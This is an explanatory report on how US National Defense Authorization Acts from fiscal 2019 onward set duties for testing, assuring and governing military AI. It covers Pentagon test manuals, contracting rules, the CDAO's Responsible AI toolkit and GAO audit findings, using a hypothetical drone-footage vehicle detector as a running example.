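# How Defense Authorization Law Has Shaped US Requirements for Testing and Assuring AI Systems

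## What is a defense authorization act, and how does it become a test that an AI system must pass?

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly United States law that sets policy for the military and authorizes spending on it. Each act is named for the fiscal year it covers, which begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year. The president signed the fiscal 2026 act, for example, in December 2025. Since fiscal 2019, Congress has also used these acts to legislate on artificial intelligence. They determine who in the Department of Defense is responsible for AI, how the department's staff must test AI systems, and what the companies that sell those systems must do. The department is also known as the Pentagon, and since September 2025 the executive branch has also called it the Department of War.

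Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since the first in 1961, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). Few other American laws have such a record. This is partly because the two committees in charge follow the same procedures and calendar each year, and partly because many of the powers an act grants lapse when the fiscal year ends. Because everyone expects the bill to pass, members of Congress also add other legislation to it, which gives more of them a reason to vote for it. The final House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a water projects act and a forestry act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls the annual act one of the few "must-pass" bills and notes that Congress used the fiscal 2019 act to shut the Chinese firms Huawei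 and ZTE out of government telecommunications. An AI provision that might stall in committee as a separate bill can likewise become law as a section of the defense act, alongside military pay.

### Money, committees and the final text

A defense authorization act creates or continues programs and sets out what Congress thinks they should cost, but it supplies no money. The legal power to commit federal funds comes from separate appropriations acts, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains in its *Defense Primer* on the NDAA process. For fiscal 2027, for example, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a 3.6 percent military pay raise into its authorization bill. The money for it is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), which opens with the wording that provides funds, "out of any money in the Treasury not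 otherwise appropriated". Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $202.9 billion in that bill for pay and benefits, enough to cover the raise. Congress can therefore order the Pentagon to set up a team of AI evaluators without settling whether the team will be funded.

The yearly cycle starts around the first Monday in February, when the president's budget request is due. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees hold hearings, and each then writes its own bill in sessions called markups, where members debate and vote on amendments. Each chamber can amend its bill on the floor, sometimes a hundred times or more. Since the Constitution requires both chambers to pass identical text, negotiators mainly from the two committees settle the differences, traditionally in a conference committee. The chambers can accept or reject the resulting conference report but not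 amend it.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The full House passed it in July by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The text was still not law on December 8, when the House committee released a 4,110-page compromise as a new bill. Smith reported that day that the Senate wanted to fold it into a larger package with stopgap funding for the government.

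Section numbers follow the act's division into titles. Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act is in Title II, which covers research, development, test and evaluation, and section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act is in Title XV, which covers cyberspace. Negotiators often renumber sections, so a number quoted from a committee's bill in June may refer to a different provision in the final law.

### Which words bind

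The numbered sections of an enacted law bind the Pentagon, but much of the official-looking text published with them has less force. Each committee publishes a report with its bill, and the Congressional Research Service's companion *Defense Primer* (2025), on navigating the act, distinguishes two kinds of passage in these reports. "Directive report language" instructs a named official to do something by a set date. It is not legally binding, but officials generally comply as if it were a mandate. Other passages only record the committee's views. The final compromise comes with a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators list what they dropped under the heading "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted". Readers can use this list to find out what became of an AI proposal.

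The Pentagon also issues directives, instructions and manuals that bind its own staff, and it can revise them without a vote in Congress. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity, instructions and manuals set out what staff must do in testing, and guidebooks explain how. The best-known of these documents in the AI field is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The existing review of autonomous weapons rests on department policy, not law, though the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in its fiscal 2027 bill to write the review into statute.

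### A vehicle detector and the vocabulary of testing

Suppose the Army wants a program that flags vehicles in drone footage. Engineers build it with machine learning, showing a model many thousands of images that people have labeled "vehicle" or "no vehicle" and adjusting the model until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down a rule for recognizing a truck, so engineers can't check the program by reading its rules and have to run it instead. Test and evaluation means running a system under set conditions and judging from the results whether it does what it should.

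Suppose the testers use 1,000 new images, of which 100 contain a vehicle. The program flags 90 images, 80 of them correctly.

- Precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 80/90, or 89 percent.
- Recall, the share of the vehicle images that it finds, is 80/100, or 80 percent.
- Accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is (80 + 890)/1,000, or 97 percent.

Accuracy makes the program look better than it is here, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90 percent. All three measures appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems. The manual also has rules about who can use which images. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth, independent set to themselves so that developers can't train the model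 on it. This set must include conditions that are new to the model.

Developmental testing takes place during design, when engineers can still change the system. The program office and its contractor look for faults and check the detector against its specifications. Operational testing comes before wide fielding. Real users operate the system under realistic conditions, including an adversary who hides trucks under netting. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance. An analyst who has checked forty false alarms in one shift may stop looking at the flags, however high the detector's recall is.

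Verification is the check that the detector was built to its specification, for example 90 percent recall in daylight. Validation is the check that the specification fits the intended use. If the unit works mostly at night, the detector can pass verification and still be useless. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation set" for the images they tune a model on, which is a different matter.)

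Assurance is the broadest of these terms. It means confidence, justified by tests, analysis and monitoring, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. For machine learning, testing alone rarely justifies that confidence. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output and because the inner workings of models are hard to inspect. Testers therefore also use simulation, mathematical proofs about software, and records of how the developer worked.

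### One duty, from statute to test plan

The duty to address data poisoning is a useful example because it appears at both ends of the chain from statute to test. If an enemy slips a few hundred pictures of one type of truck, each labeled "no vehicle", into a detector's training set, the detector might miss that type of truck while its overall scores barely change.

In section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, but the section itself contains no test or score. Basumallik and colleagues list data poisoning, insider threats and tampering among the risks that the framework must cover.

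Next the department has to turn the order into policy, as it has done for operational testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for all systems, and the manual on AI adds detail. The military services then update their own rules to match. The instruction took effect on December 9, 2024, and the Department of the Air Force's *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025), which replaced the older text on operational testing, followed on February 28.

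None of this binds the company that makes the detector, since department policy applies only to the department's people. A company takes on duties by contract, and standard terms for defense contracts come from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's addition to the government-wide purchasing rules. Section 1513 therefore calls for an amendment to the DFARS "or other similar action". The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) points out in *CMMC for AI?* that the framework must also be added to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, under which contractors show that they meet security standards.

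The Department of Defense handles such rules as a list of cases, published in documents such as *Open DFARS Cases as of February 02, 2024* (2024). For section 834 of the fiscal 2024 act, on magnets and certain metals, an official told a drafting team on January 24, 2024, about a month after the act became law, to propose a rule and report by April 10. Other sections take far longer. The department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, a memo that changes the rules for contracting officers immediately, put into effect part of another fiscal 2024 section, a ban on certain contracts with Chinese military companies. It replaced a memo dated December 18, 2025, so it came roughly two years or more after the statute. Part of such a gap can be deliberate, because Congress may postpone a ban's start date. The existing rules are also changing, and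 JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* warns of confusion while new clauses are added and old ones removed at different speeds.

The next step is the contract, where a standard clause can oblige the developer to protect its training data. But testers also need to see that data, and they usually have to negotiate for access. Under the Department of Defense manual, test organizations work with the program manager to get contract terms that give them access to training and validation datasets, the trained model and the developer's methods. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the contract determines how much of the training data the government can see, and therefore sets the limits of any verification and validation. If the Army forgot to ask for the labeled images, its testers cannot search them for mislabeled trucks. They can only run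 the finished detector on many pictures and hope that one shows a truck it misidentifies.

The last document is the test and evaluation master plan, or a shorter strategy with the same purpose. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* lists its minimum contents, including test objectives, metrics, a schedule, entry and exit criteria for each phase, and the funding source. For AI systems, the manual adds descriptions of the data and the model, and plans for teaming with human users and for monitoring after fielding. The more detailed operational test plans must account for malicious data poisoning, and tests of how well a system survives attack must include such poisoning.

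The manual is a year older than section 1513, so testers already had to look for poisoning before Congress ordered the Pentagon to make contractors guard against it. The statute added a contractor requirement to a process that already ended in testing. When a defense act leads to a test that an AI system must pass, Congress creates the obligation to test, but the Pentagon sets the passing score. The required recall for a vehicle detector, for example, comes from the program's own requirements.

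### Where a duty stalls

Basumallik and colleagues reviewed several sections of the fiscal 2026 act six months after enactment, and their findings show how a duty can be valid law and still produce no visible result. Congress had told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. As of June 30, they found no public evidence of whether the committee existed. The Pentagon didn't have to announce it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had missed the deadline or met it without saying so. The section also provided no staff or budget. Busy senior officials may delegate such work to people who can draft a report but can't settle a dispute between offices.

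Vague wording also weakens a requirement. In another section, Congress required both "governance structures" for AI models and assessment levels based on "ultimate use case-based risk", but defined neither term. The Pentagon could meet these requirements with a serious review or just a chart, and a congressional committee would struggle to prove that either fell short.

Waivers let officials openly set requirements aside. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in Directive 3000.09 for urgent military need, and in the fiscal 2026 act Congress kept that power and asked for written notice within 30 days. Requirements set by statute are harder to avoid unless Congress includes an exception in the law, as it did in its ban on DeepSeek and other AI from certain countries. The secretary can waive that ban case by case for purposes such as research and evaluation, according to the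 Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The test manual also allows exceptions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent overseer of operational testing, approves these for major programs.

When a duty in the act stalls, Congress can mostly just ask about it. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the secretary of defense to request a briefing on the steering committee within 60 days. The usual tools are such letters, hearings and the next year's act, and they work when a member of Congress stays interested in the issue.

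### Commissioning a weapon and buying a model

The Army commissions the vehicle detector, writes its specification, and pays for its development, so Army testers can be involved while the design can still change. By contrast, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, for all kinds of customers and sell access to them. These models exist before the military seeks to buy them, and the developer usually keeps the training data and the model's internal parameters to itself.

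This makes most of the terms above harder to apply. Verification requires a specification, and the Pentagon did not write one. Validation requires an intended use, but one model may both summarize intelligence reports and write software, and each use needs its own check. Testers who cannot see what the developer trained on have a harder time guaranteeing that their test set is independent. The developer may also replace the model within months, and the old test results then apply to a version that is no longer in use.

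The contract also gives less help with commercial products. Under the rewritten DFARS, a clause does not apply to them unless its instructions mention them, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, an analysis on the website of the law firm Wiley. A duty that binds the maker of a custom-built detector can therefore fail to cover an off-the-shelf model because the drafters left out a line. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests asking for bids with different amounts of data sharing and weighing the price of each against the testing it would save. That is sensible when the buyer is paying for the whole development, but it is probably less effective with a company for which the Pentagon is one customer among many.

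An article in the National Law Review argues that "AI contracting" is not a separate category, and that existing rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls and supply chains already apply to purchased models. Those rules mostly do not address the quality of a model's answers. The main testing documents do not yet cover generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The Department of Defense manual excludes it until test procedures for it mature, and the guidebook leaves it to a future edition. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress ordered a common framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon uses, with a deadline of June 2027.

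## What did the acts for fiscal years 2019 to 2025 require of military AI?

Before the fiscal 2026 act, Congress mostly asked the Pentagon for officials, plans and reports on AI, and only occasionally for tests. Defense authorization acts contain most of the AI provisions that Congress has passed, according to ETO, a Georgetown University project that catalogs AI laws. Section numbers restart in every act, so a citation needs the year. For example, section 235 covers ethics in purchasing in the fiscal 2021 act but target-recognition software in the fiscal 2025 act.

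### Fiscal 2019: an official, a plan and a commission

The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, two months before President Trump signed the fiscal 2019 act. Congress gave this work a basis in law in section 238 of the act. The US Code's *Research and development projects* (2020) prints the section with its amendments up to January 2021. The secretary of defense had one year, until August 13, 2019, to name a senior official responsible for AI and to define AI for the department's use. The official's duties included writing a strategic plan, making sure that laboratories and test ranges had the staff and capabilities needed for AI work, and helping to develop ethical and legal policies.

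Section 238 mentions testing mainly as something to speed up. One of its aims is "accelerating the development, testing, and fielding" of AI, and it does not state what a test has to establish. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), written two weeks after the signing, likewise described the section as a call for a strategic plan and better coordination.

The Defense Department missed Congress's deadline for defining AI. The US government had no official definition when Congress set the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). The department's 2018 AI strategy described AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a steering group did not approve that wording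 for the whole department until March 2020, almost seven months after the deadline.

Section 238 also called for a study of AI, which turned out to be more useful on testing than the rest of the section. In December 2018 the center's director asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization, for an independent assessment in the spirit of that study. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf 2019) reported the results. According to the trade outlet FedScoop, RAND found that the department's testing was too weak to ensure the performance and safety of the AI it fielded. Tarraf told the outlet that many applications "are not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems". RAND recommended, among other things, that every funded AI effort include a budget for testing. It would have been easy for Congress to write that into a later act and for auditors to check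 it.

Section 1051 of the same act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body to consider how the country should advance AI for security and defense. The American Institute of Physics names Representative Elise Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind it. ExecutiveGov's *Congress Wants DoD to Prioritize Machine Learning, AI Tech Programs* reported that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on 15 appointed members who would meet until October 2020. The Commission did not issue its final report until March 1, 2021.

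### Fiscal 2020: legal review and test ranges

Two provisions of the fiscal 2020 act came closer to assurance, though neither was only about AI. Section 232 gave the secretary 180 days, until June 17, 2020, to set up a process for keeping policy up to date with emerging technology as the department developed it. The process had to include "continuous legal review" of weapons and other systems that use such technology, and the statute lists AI and autonomous technology as examples. Legal review is a real check, but lawyers assess whether using a weapon would be lawful and depend on testers to find out how it behaves.

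Section 232 requires a role in the process for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, three under secretaries, the heads of the military departments and certain combatant commanders, but not for DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent tester. Section 238, as amended, has a similar list of officials who must receive responsibilities for AI, including testing. That list also omits DOT&E, though the secretary could add other officials, including DOT&E.

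In section 252, Congress asked for a master plan for the department's laboratories and test ranges by January 1, 2021. The plan had to list deficiencies by location and projects to fix them, with a cost estimate and schedule for each project. This was more concrete than most AI provisions of the time, but it covered facilities of every kind. Section 256 required a strategy for teaching service members about AI, which the department issued in September 2020.

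### Fiscal 2021: whether the Pentagon could buy AI responsibly

The fiscal 2021 act became law on January 1, 2021. Section 232 moved the AI center's director up the Pentagon hierarchy by requiring the director to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense for two years, and the Pentagon made the change. Section 808 authorized the director to award up to $75 million in new contracts through fiscal 2025.

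Section 235 of the act comes closest to AI assurance. According to the *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), the secretary of defense had 180 days, until June 30, 2021, to assess whether the department had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that the AI it acquired was ethically and responsibly developed. A briefing to Congress was due within 30 days of the assessment.

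Congress required an assessment of whether the department was able to buy only responsibly developed AI, but didn't require the department to do so. The secretary could have complied by reporting that the department was not able to.

Later audits suggest that this ability was still limited. A GAO review of how the Pentagon buys AI, reported by the news site FEDweek, found that the military services lacked guidance specific to AI purchases and that some offices had written their own informal material. GAO concluded that department-wide guidance was needed. A later GAO review of the Pentagon's business systems listed AI acquisition guidance as still in development. The reviews show that contracting staff went without common instructions for years after the section 235 assessment was due. They did not examine compliance with that section, so whether the secretary delivered the assessment on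 time can't be determined from them.

The act also allowed the secretary to create a steering committee on emerging technology, which would end in October 2024. The fiscal 2026 act required a similar committee on advanced AI.

### What became of the Commission's advice on testing

The Commission's final report stated that "an entirely new type of T&E [test and evaluation] will be needed". *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, quotes the Commission's main recommendation on testing, which is that every military service should set up a framework and a culture in which testing is a continuous part of requirements writing, development, deployment, training and maintenance.

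Continuous testing is a big change for military programs, which have traditionally tested a system in phases and then fielded it. If the Army retrains its vehicle detector every month on new footage, each month's version is a slightly different program, so a test report on the January version is weak evidence about the June version. Continuous testing means paying testers for as long as the system is in service.

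The fiscal 2022 act required the Pentagon to respond to that framework but not to adopt it. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, section 247 required the secretary to report at least once a year for fiscal 2022 and 2023 on each of the Commission's recommendations for the department, giving either a plan for carrying it out or a reason why that was inadvisable or not feasible. The Pentagon could therefore lawfully decline any recommendation, including the one on testing, if it explained why.

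Congress did act on some of the Commission's wider concerns. Section 1531 of the same act set up a working group, with members from at least ten Pentagon offices, to plan the computing infrastructure for developing and testing AI. The group had to report within 180 days. Section 7224 of the fiscal 2023 act required the White House budget office to consider the Commission's recommendations when advising civilian agencies on AI. The Pentagon came closest to continuous testing in its own 2024 test manual, which required plans for monitoring AI systems after fielding.

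### Fiscal 2022 and 2023: measuring adoption

Section 226 of the fiscal 2022 act gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until June 25, 2022, to identify objectives for bringing AI into the department's platforms, processes and operations. The services and other offices had to create metrics for those objectives. Although the section's title mentions performance metrics, the metrics measure how well the department is adopting AI, in areas such as skill gaps, investment in modernization, war games and logistics. A service could do well on all of them even if its AI systems were inaccurate.

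The fiscal 2023 act continued in this direction. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* describes three main provisions for the Pentagon:

- Section 212 updated the 2018 duties after the Pentagon folded its AI center into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).
- Section 1513 called for priority projects on data and AI, and made the deputy secretary responsible for holding other offices to account for them, including for AI security. It has nothing to do with section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act.
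- Section 1554 gave Cyber Command and the department's chief information officer 270 days to write a five-year plan for using AI in cyber operations.

Congress strengthened one duty between the two acts. In section 232 of the fiscal 2022 act, it asked the Pentagon whether shared data repositories for AI developers were feasible and advisable. In section 212 of the fiscal 2023 act, it ordered the secretary to establish them and to brief the defense committees by July 1, 2023.

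Congress gave the Coast Guard, an armed service outside the Pentagon, one year to name a senior AI official and two years to produce a strategic plan. It had given the Pentagon much the same instructions in 2018.

### Fiscal 2024 and 2025: flaws and target recognition

The fiscal 2024 act passed 310 to 118 in the House and 87 to 13 in the Senate (Harris 2023, *Congress passed the FY24 defense policy bill*). Section 1544 is a long list of plans, strategies and guidance on AI, including a strategic plan for generative AI. Parts of it closely follow GAO's 2022 recommendations for common terminology, performance indicators and a procedure for reviewing the AI strategy. The Pentagon had already started on these before President Biden signed the act in December 2023. The CDAO issued a lexicon that September and a new strategy in November.

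Section 1542 was more of a departure. It gave the CDAO 180 days to develop a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, for the foundation models that the Pentagon was integrating into its work. These are large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The requirement depended on available funding, and Harris noted that the Pentagon was then running on a stopgap funding bill, which barred most new initiatives. A bug bounty also provides limited assurance. Participants look where they expect to find flaws, so their reports can prove that a flaw exists but are a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

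Section 235 of the fiscal 2025 act is the clearest testing duty of the period because it specifies an official, a type of software, a program and deadlines. According to ETO's summary, the CDAO had until June 1, 2025, to develop a venue and testing processes for comparing automated target recognition algorithms, which pick out objects such as tanks in sensor data. The department then had until September 1 to test the algorithms from Replicator, its program for fielding large numbers of cheap autonomous drones.

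It has no passing score, however. A competition on common test data shows which algorithm is best, but the best may still not be good enough to use. If three programs find 55, 60 and 70 percent of the tanks, the third wins, and commanders still have to decide whether missing three tanks in ten is acceptable.

Section 225 of the same act required the CDAO's governing council to assess AI models for national security risks and develop strategies to prevent adversaries from gaining access to the models. Section 6504 placed an AI Security Center in the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI systems from attack. Other sections covered annual reports on autonomous weapons and a policy statement on AI and nuclear weapons.

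The table lists the main provisions of the seven acts.

| Act | Section | Duty and deadline | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2019 | 238 | Name an AI official and define AI by August 13, 2019 | AI center's director took the role; definition approved March 2020 |
| Fiscal 2019 | 1051 | Commission to study AI and national security, at first until October 2020 | Final report March 2021 |
| Fiscal 2020 | 232 | Process for updating policy and legal review by June 17, 2020 | None known |
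| Fiscal 2020 | 252 | Plan for laboratories and test ranges by January 1, 2021 | None known |
| Fiscal 2021 | 232 | AI center reports to the deputy secretary for two years | Pentagon complied |
| Fiscal 2021 | 235 | Assess ability to acquire responsibly developed AI by June 30, 2021 | Assessment not known; purchasing guidance still missing later |
| Fiscal 2022 | 226 | Objectives for AI use by June 25, 2022, with metrics | None known |
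| Fiscal 2022 | 247 | Answer the Commission's recommendations yearly, fiscal 2022 and 2023 | None known |
| Fiscal 2023 | 1554 | Five-year plan for AI in cyber operations within 270 days | None known |
| Fiscal 2024 | 1542 | Develop a bug bounty for foundation models within 180 days | None known |
| Fiscal 2024 | 1544 | Plans and guidance on AI, including strategy reviews and indicators | GAO accepted Pentagon action on matching recommendations |
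| Fiscal 2025 | 235 | Test venue by June 1, 2025; Replicator algorithms tested by September 1 | None known |

### What the auditors found

Many of these duties end in a briefing or report to the defense committees, which need not be public. GAO's work is therefore the best outside evidence of compliance, though it is indirect. GAO began its 2022 review in response to a request in a House committee report, not in the act. It compared the Pentagon's AI strategies with GAO's own criteria for a good strategy, and did not check compliance with the acts section by section.

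The Defense Department's AI strategies and related plans covered ethical values more fully than risks or performance measures. Of nine documents, six fully covered ethical values. None fully covered the risks of adopting AI, and five omitted them entirely. Only one had complete milestones and performance measures.

GAO also found that the inventory of AI projects the AI center sent to Congress in April 2021 excluded classified activities. This is a serious gap for anyone checking whether the department tests its AI, because some of the most consequential systems are likely to be classified.

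The Pentagon agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations. Six are now closed as implemented, according to the status page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but two of those closures are weak evidence of what the acts achieved. One concerned a roadmap for the inventory. The Pentagon produced it at the request of the White House budget office, following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so Congress deserves little of the credit. The other concerned the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. Congress had ordered changes to it in section 227 of the fiscal 2022 act. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed to GAO that the department had stopped supporting the platform and adopted alternatives, and GAO accepted this as meeting the intent of its recommendation.

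In the recommendation that remains open, GAO asked for guidance defining the roles of the services and other offices that work together on AI. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024 but not the directive that was meant to follow it, and in August 2025 the Pentagon reorganized the office. A year later, officials told GAO that they expected to finish by April 2027, more than six years after the fiscal 2021 act. By the time that act passed, section 238 already required the secretary to assign these responsibilities, including those for testing.

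GAO also found that the Pentagon had not assigned any organization to define and identify its AI workforce, FEDweek reported. Congress took up the same problem in section 221 of the fiscal 2025 act, which requires a chief recruitment officer for digital engineering. In a 2026 review of AI purchasing at several agencies, including the Pentagon, GAO found that they were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

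### Did Congress move towards standards?

To some extent, the seven acts moved from organizing and reporting towards substantive standards. In 2018 Congress asked for an official and a plan, and by the end of 2024 it was ordering tests of specific algorithms by a set date. The bug bounty and the data repositories also fit this pattern.

But the move was not steady. The legal review of weapons dates from fiscal 2020, earlier than most of the planning provisions, and the fiscal 2022 metrics were about adoption. Even in the fiscal 2025 act, only one of the 22 individual AI sections on ETO's list, section 235, orders a comparative test of algorithms. Many of the others concern training, pilot projects, studies and reports. On autonomous weapons, Basumallik and colleagues see Congress building on its earlier work each year, from briefings on policy changes in fiscal 2024 to annual reports in fiscal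 2025, though this progress is in reporting.

None of the provisions in the table sets a substantive standard, meaning a rule about what result a system must achieve before anyone uses it. Congress has instead changed how precisely it describes the work it wants done. There are decent reasons for stopping there, since a minimum recall rate written into law in 2019 would have suited few of the systems of 2025, and Congress is slow to amend its numbers. But the Pentagon can meet nearly every one of these duties without showing that a single AI system works. Basumallik and colleagues find the same gap in the fiscal 2026 framework for assessing AI models, for which Congress set no performance thresholds.

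## Which Pentagon offices were made responsible for trustworthy AI, and what became of them?

Because Congress set no passing scores, Pentagon offices had to work out what trustworthy AI meant in practice. Most of that work fell to a central AI office, which has had three names and three superiors since 2018. Its responsible AI staff produced a plan and a long list of questions for developers, but had little power to require answers.

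### From the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to the CDAO

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center started in June 2018 under the Pentagon's chief information officer. It was meant to coordinate Pentagon AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The center was also meant to run large projects of its own, in areas such as disaster relief and predicting when equipment will need repair. The authority to coordinate projects is much weaker than the authority to approve them, and the threshold left out cheaper projects even though a project's cost is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

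Congress moved the center's director up to report to the deputy secretary of defense. In a memo dated December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks then merged the center with the department's analytics office, its chief data officer and a team of software specialists (DoD Inspector General, 2024). The new office, the CDAO, was running by February 1, 2022, and also reported to the deputy secretary. Hicks later said she had wanted an "empowered" office.

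The CDAO was to lead strategy and policy on data and AI, remove barriers to adoption, build shared infrastructure and spread tools that had already worked. Nearly all of these duties concern getting AI into use, so the office responsible for making AI trustworthy was also the one promoting it across the department.

### Five principles and 64 tasks

The secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and they are still the basis of what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. In brief:

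- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how the department develops and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
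- Governable: engineers build systems so that it is possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

In May 2021 Hicks reaffirmed the principles and set six priorities for putting them into practice, including governance, the trust of troops and a trained workforce. A Responsible AI Working Council, with members from across the department, then prepared the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation (S&I) Pathway* (2022). The Pathway assigns 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", to particular offices. It presents ethics as a way to adopt AI faster, on the grounds that troops will hesitate less to use a system they trust.

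### Turning "governable" into questions

The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit was meant to help program offices apply the principles. It is a public website built around SHIELD, an assessment consisting of six sequential activities. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* also offers more than 70 software tools, most of them open-source. Users can trace each element of the toolkit back to the five principles.

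To make the Army's vehicle detector "governable", the CDAO asks the team to list possible risks, including "possible emergent behaviors of the system", meaning behavior that nobody designed. The team must decide whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk. It might worry, for example, that the detector will flag farm machinery at harvest time and swamp analysts with false alarms. The engineers could then make the program pause whenever analysts have rejected more than 30 of its last 100 flags.

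The CDAO next asks whether every concern and every safeguard has "appropriate modes of assessment, and benchmarks of success and failure", so the team must decide how to test the pause and which result would count as failure. In the example test above, 10 of the detector's 90 flags were wrong, or about 11 in 100, so a threshold of 30 leaves room for ordinary errors. The team might simulate 50 bad harvests and require the program to pause in at least 48 of them.

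The toolkit also has a question about the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place, which is considerable here. Analysts can only reject flags that they see, so a detector that had stopped finding trucks would never trigger the pause. Someone would have to check a sample of the unflagged images regularly to catch that failure.

A team that worked through these questions honestly would probably build a better detector. But the team chose the thresholds of 30 and 48 itself. Another team could answer every question and still have the program pause only after analysts rejected 90 flags in 100.

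### What the offices could compel

The CDAO described the toolkit as "a voluntary process". The accompanying risk guide draws on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The CDAO cautions in the guide that the questions are not "go/no-go criteria". They also do not replace an authority to operate, the security approval software needs before it can run on Pentagon networks.

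Responsibility for the Pathway's tasks was similarly loosely assigned. The CDAO was the main overseer of AI policy, but under the Pathway it supplied guidance while the military services and defense agencies did much of the work, according to an October 2026 GAO review. The services and agencies also had to find their own staff and money for it. Binding checks on AI were mainly the job of other officials, such as operational testers and autonomous weapons reviewers.

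GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, from the Army to Cyber Command, about one AI use each in the summer of 2025, and the results give some idea of how far the voluntary guidance had spread. Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI priorities, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Yet nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to.

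Ten cases are too few to represent a department that had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and GAO warned against generalizing from them. Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models.

### Empty posts and a demotion

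A 2023 memo authorized a small responsible AI staff of ten, including an AI ethicist. Only three of those positions had been filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In April, nearly four years after the Pathway came out, CDAO records still listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks as incomplete.

The Working Council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that officials told GAO the gap had made it hard for the Joint Staff to coordinate work under the Pathway and for the Air Force to learn from other parts of the department while building its own oversight structure. The council still has no charter setting out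 its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that the council could stop meeting again.

The trade outlet DefenseScoop also reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical employees from the wider office in 2025. Budget documents for fiscal 2026 showed that the post of CDAO chief technology officer "no longer exists or manages resources".

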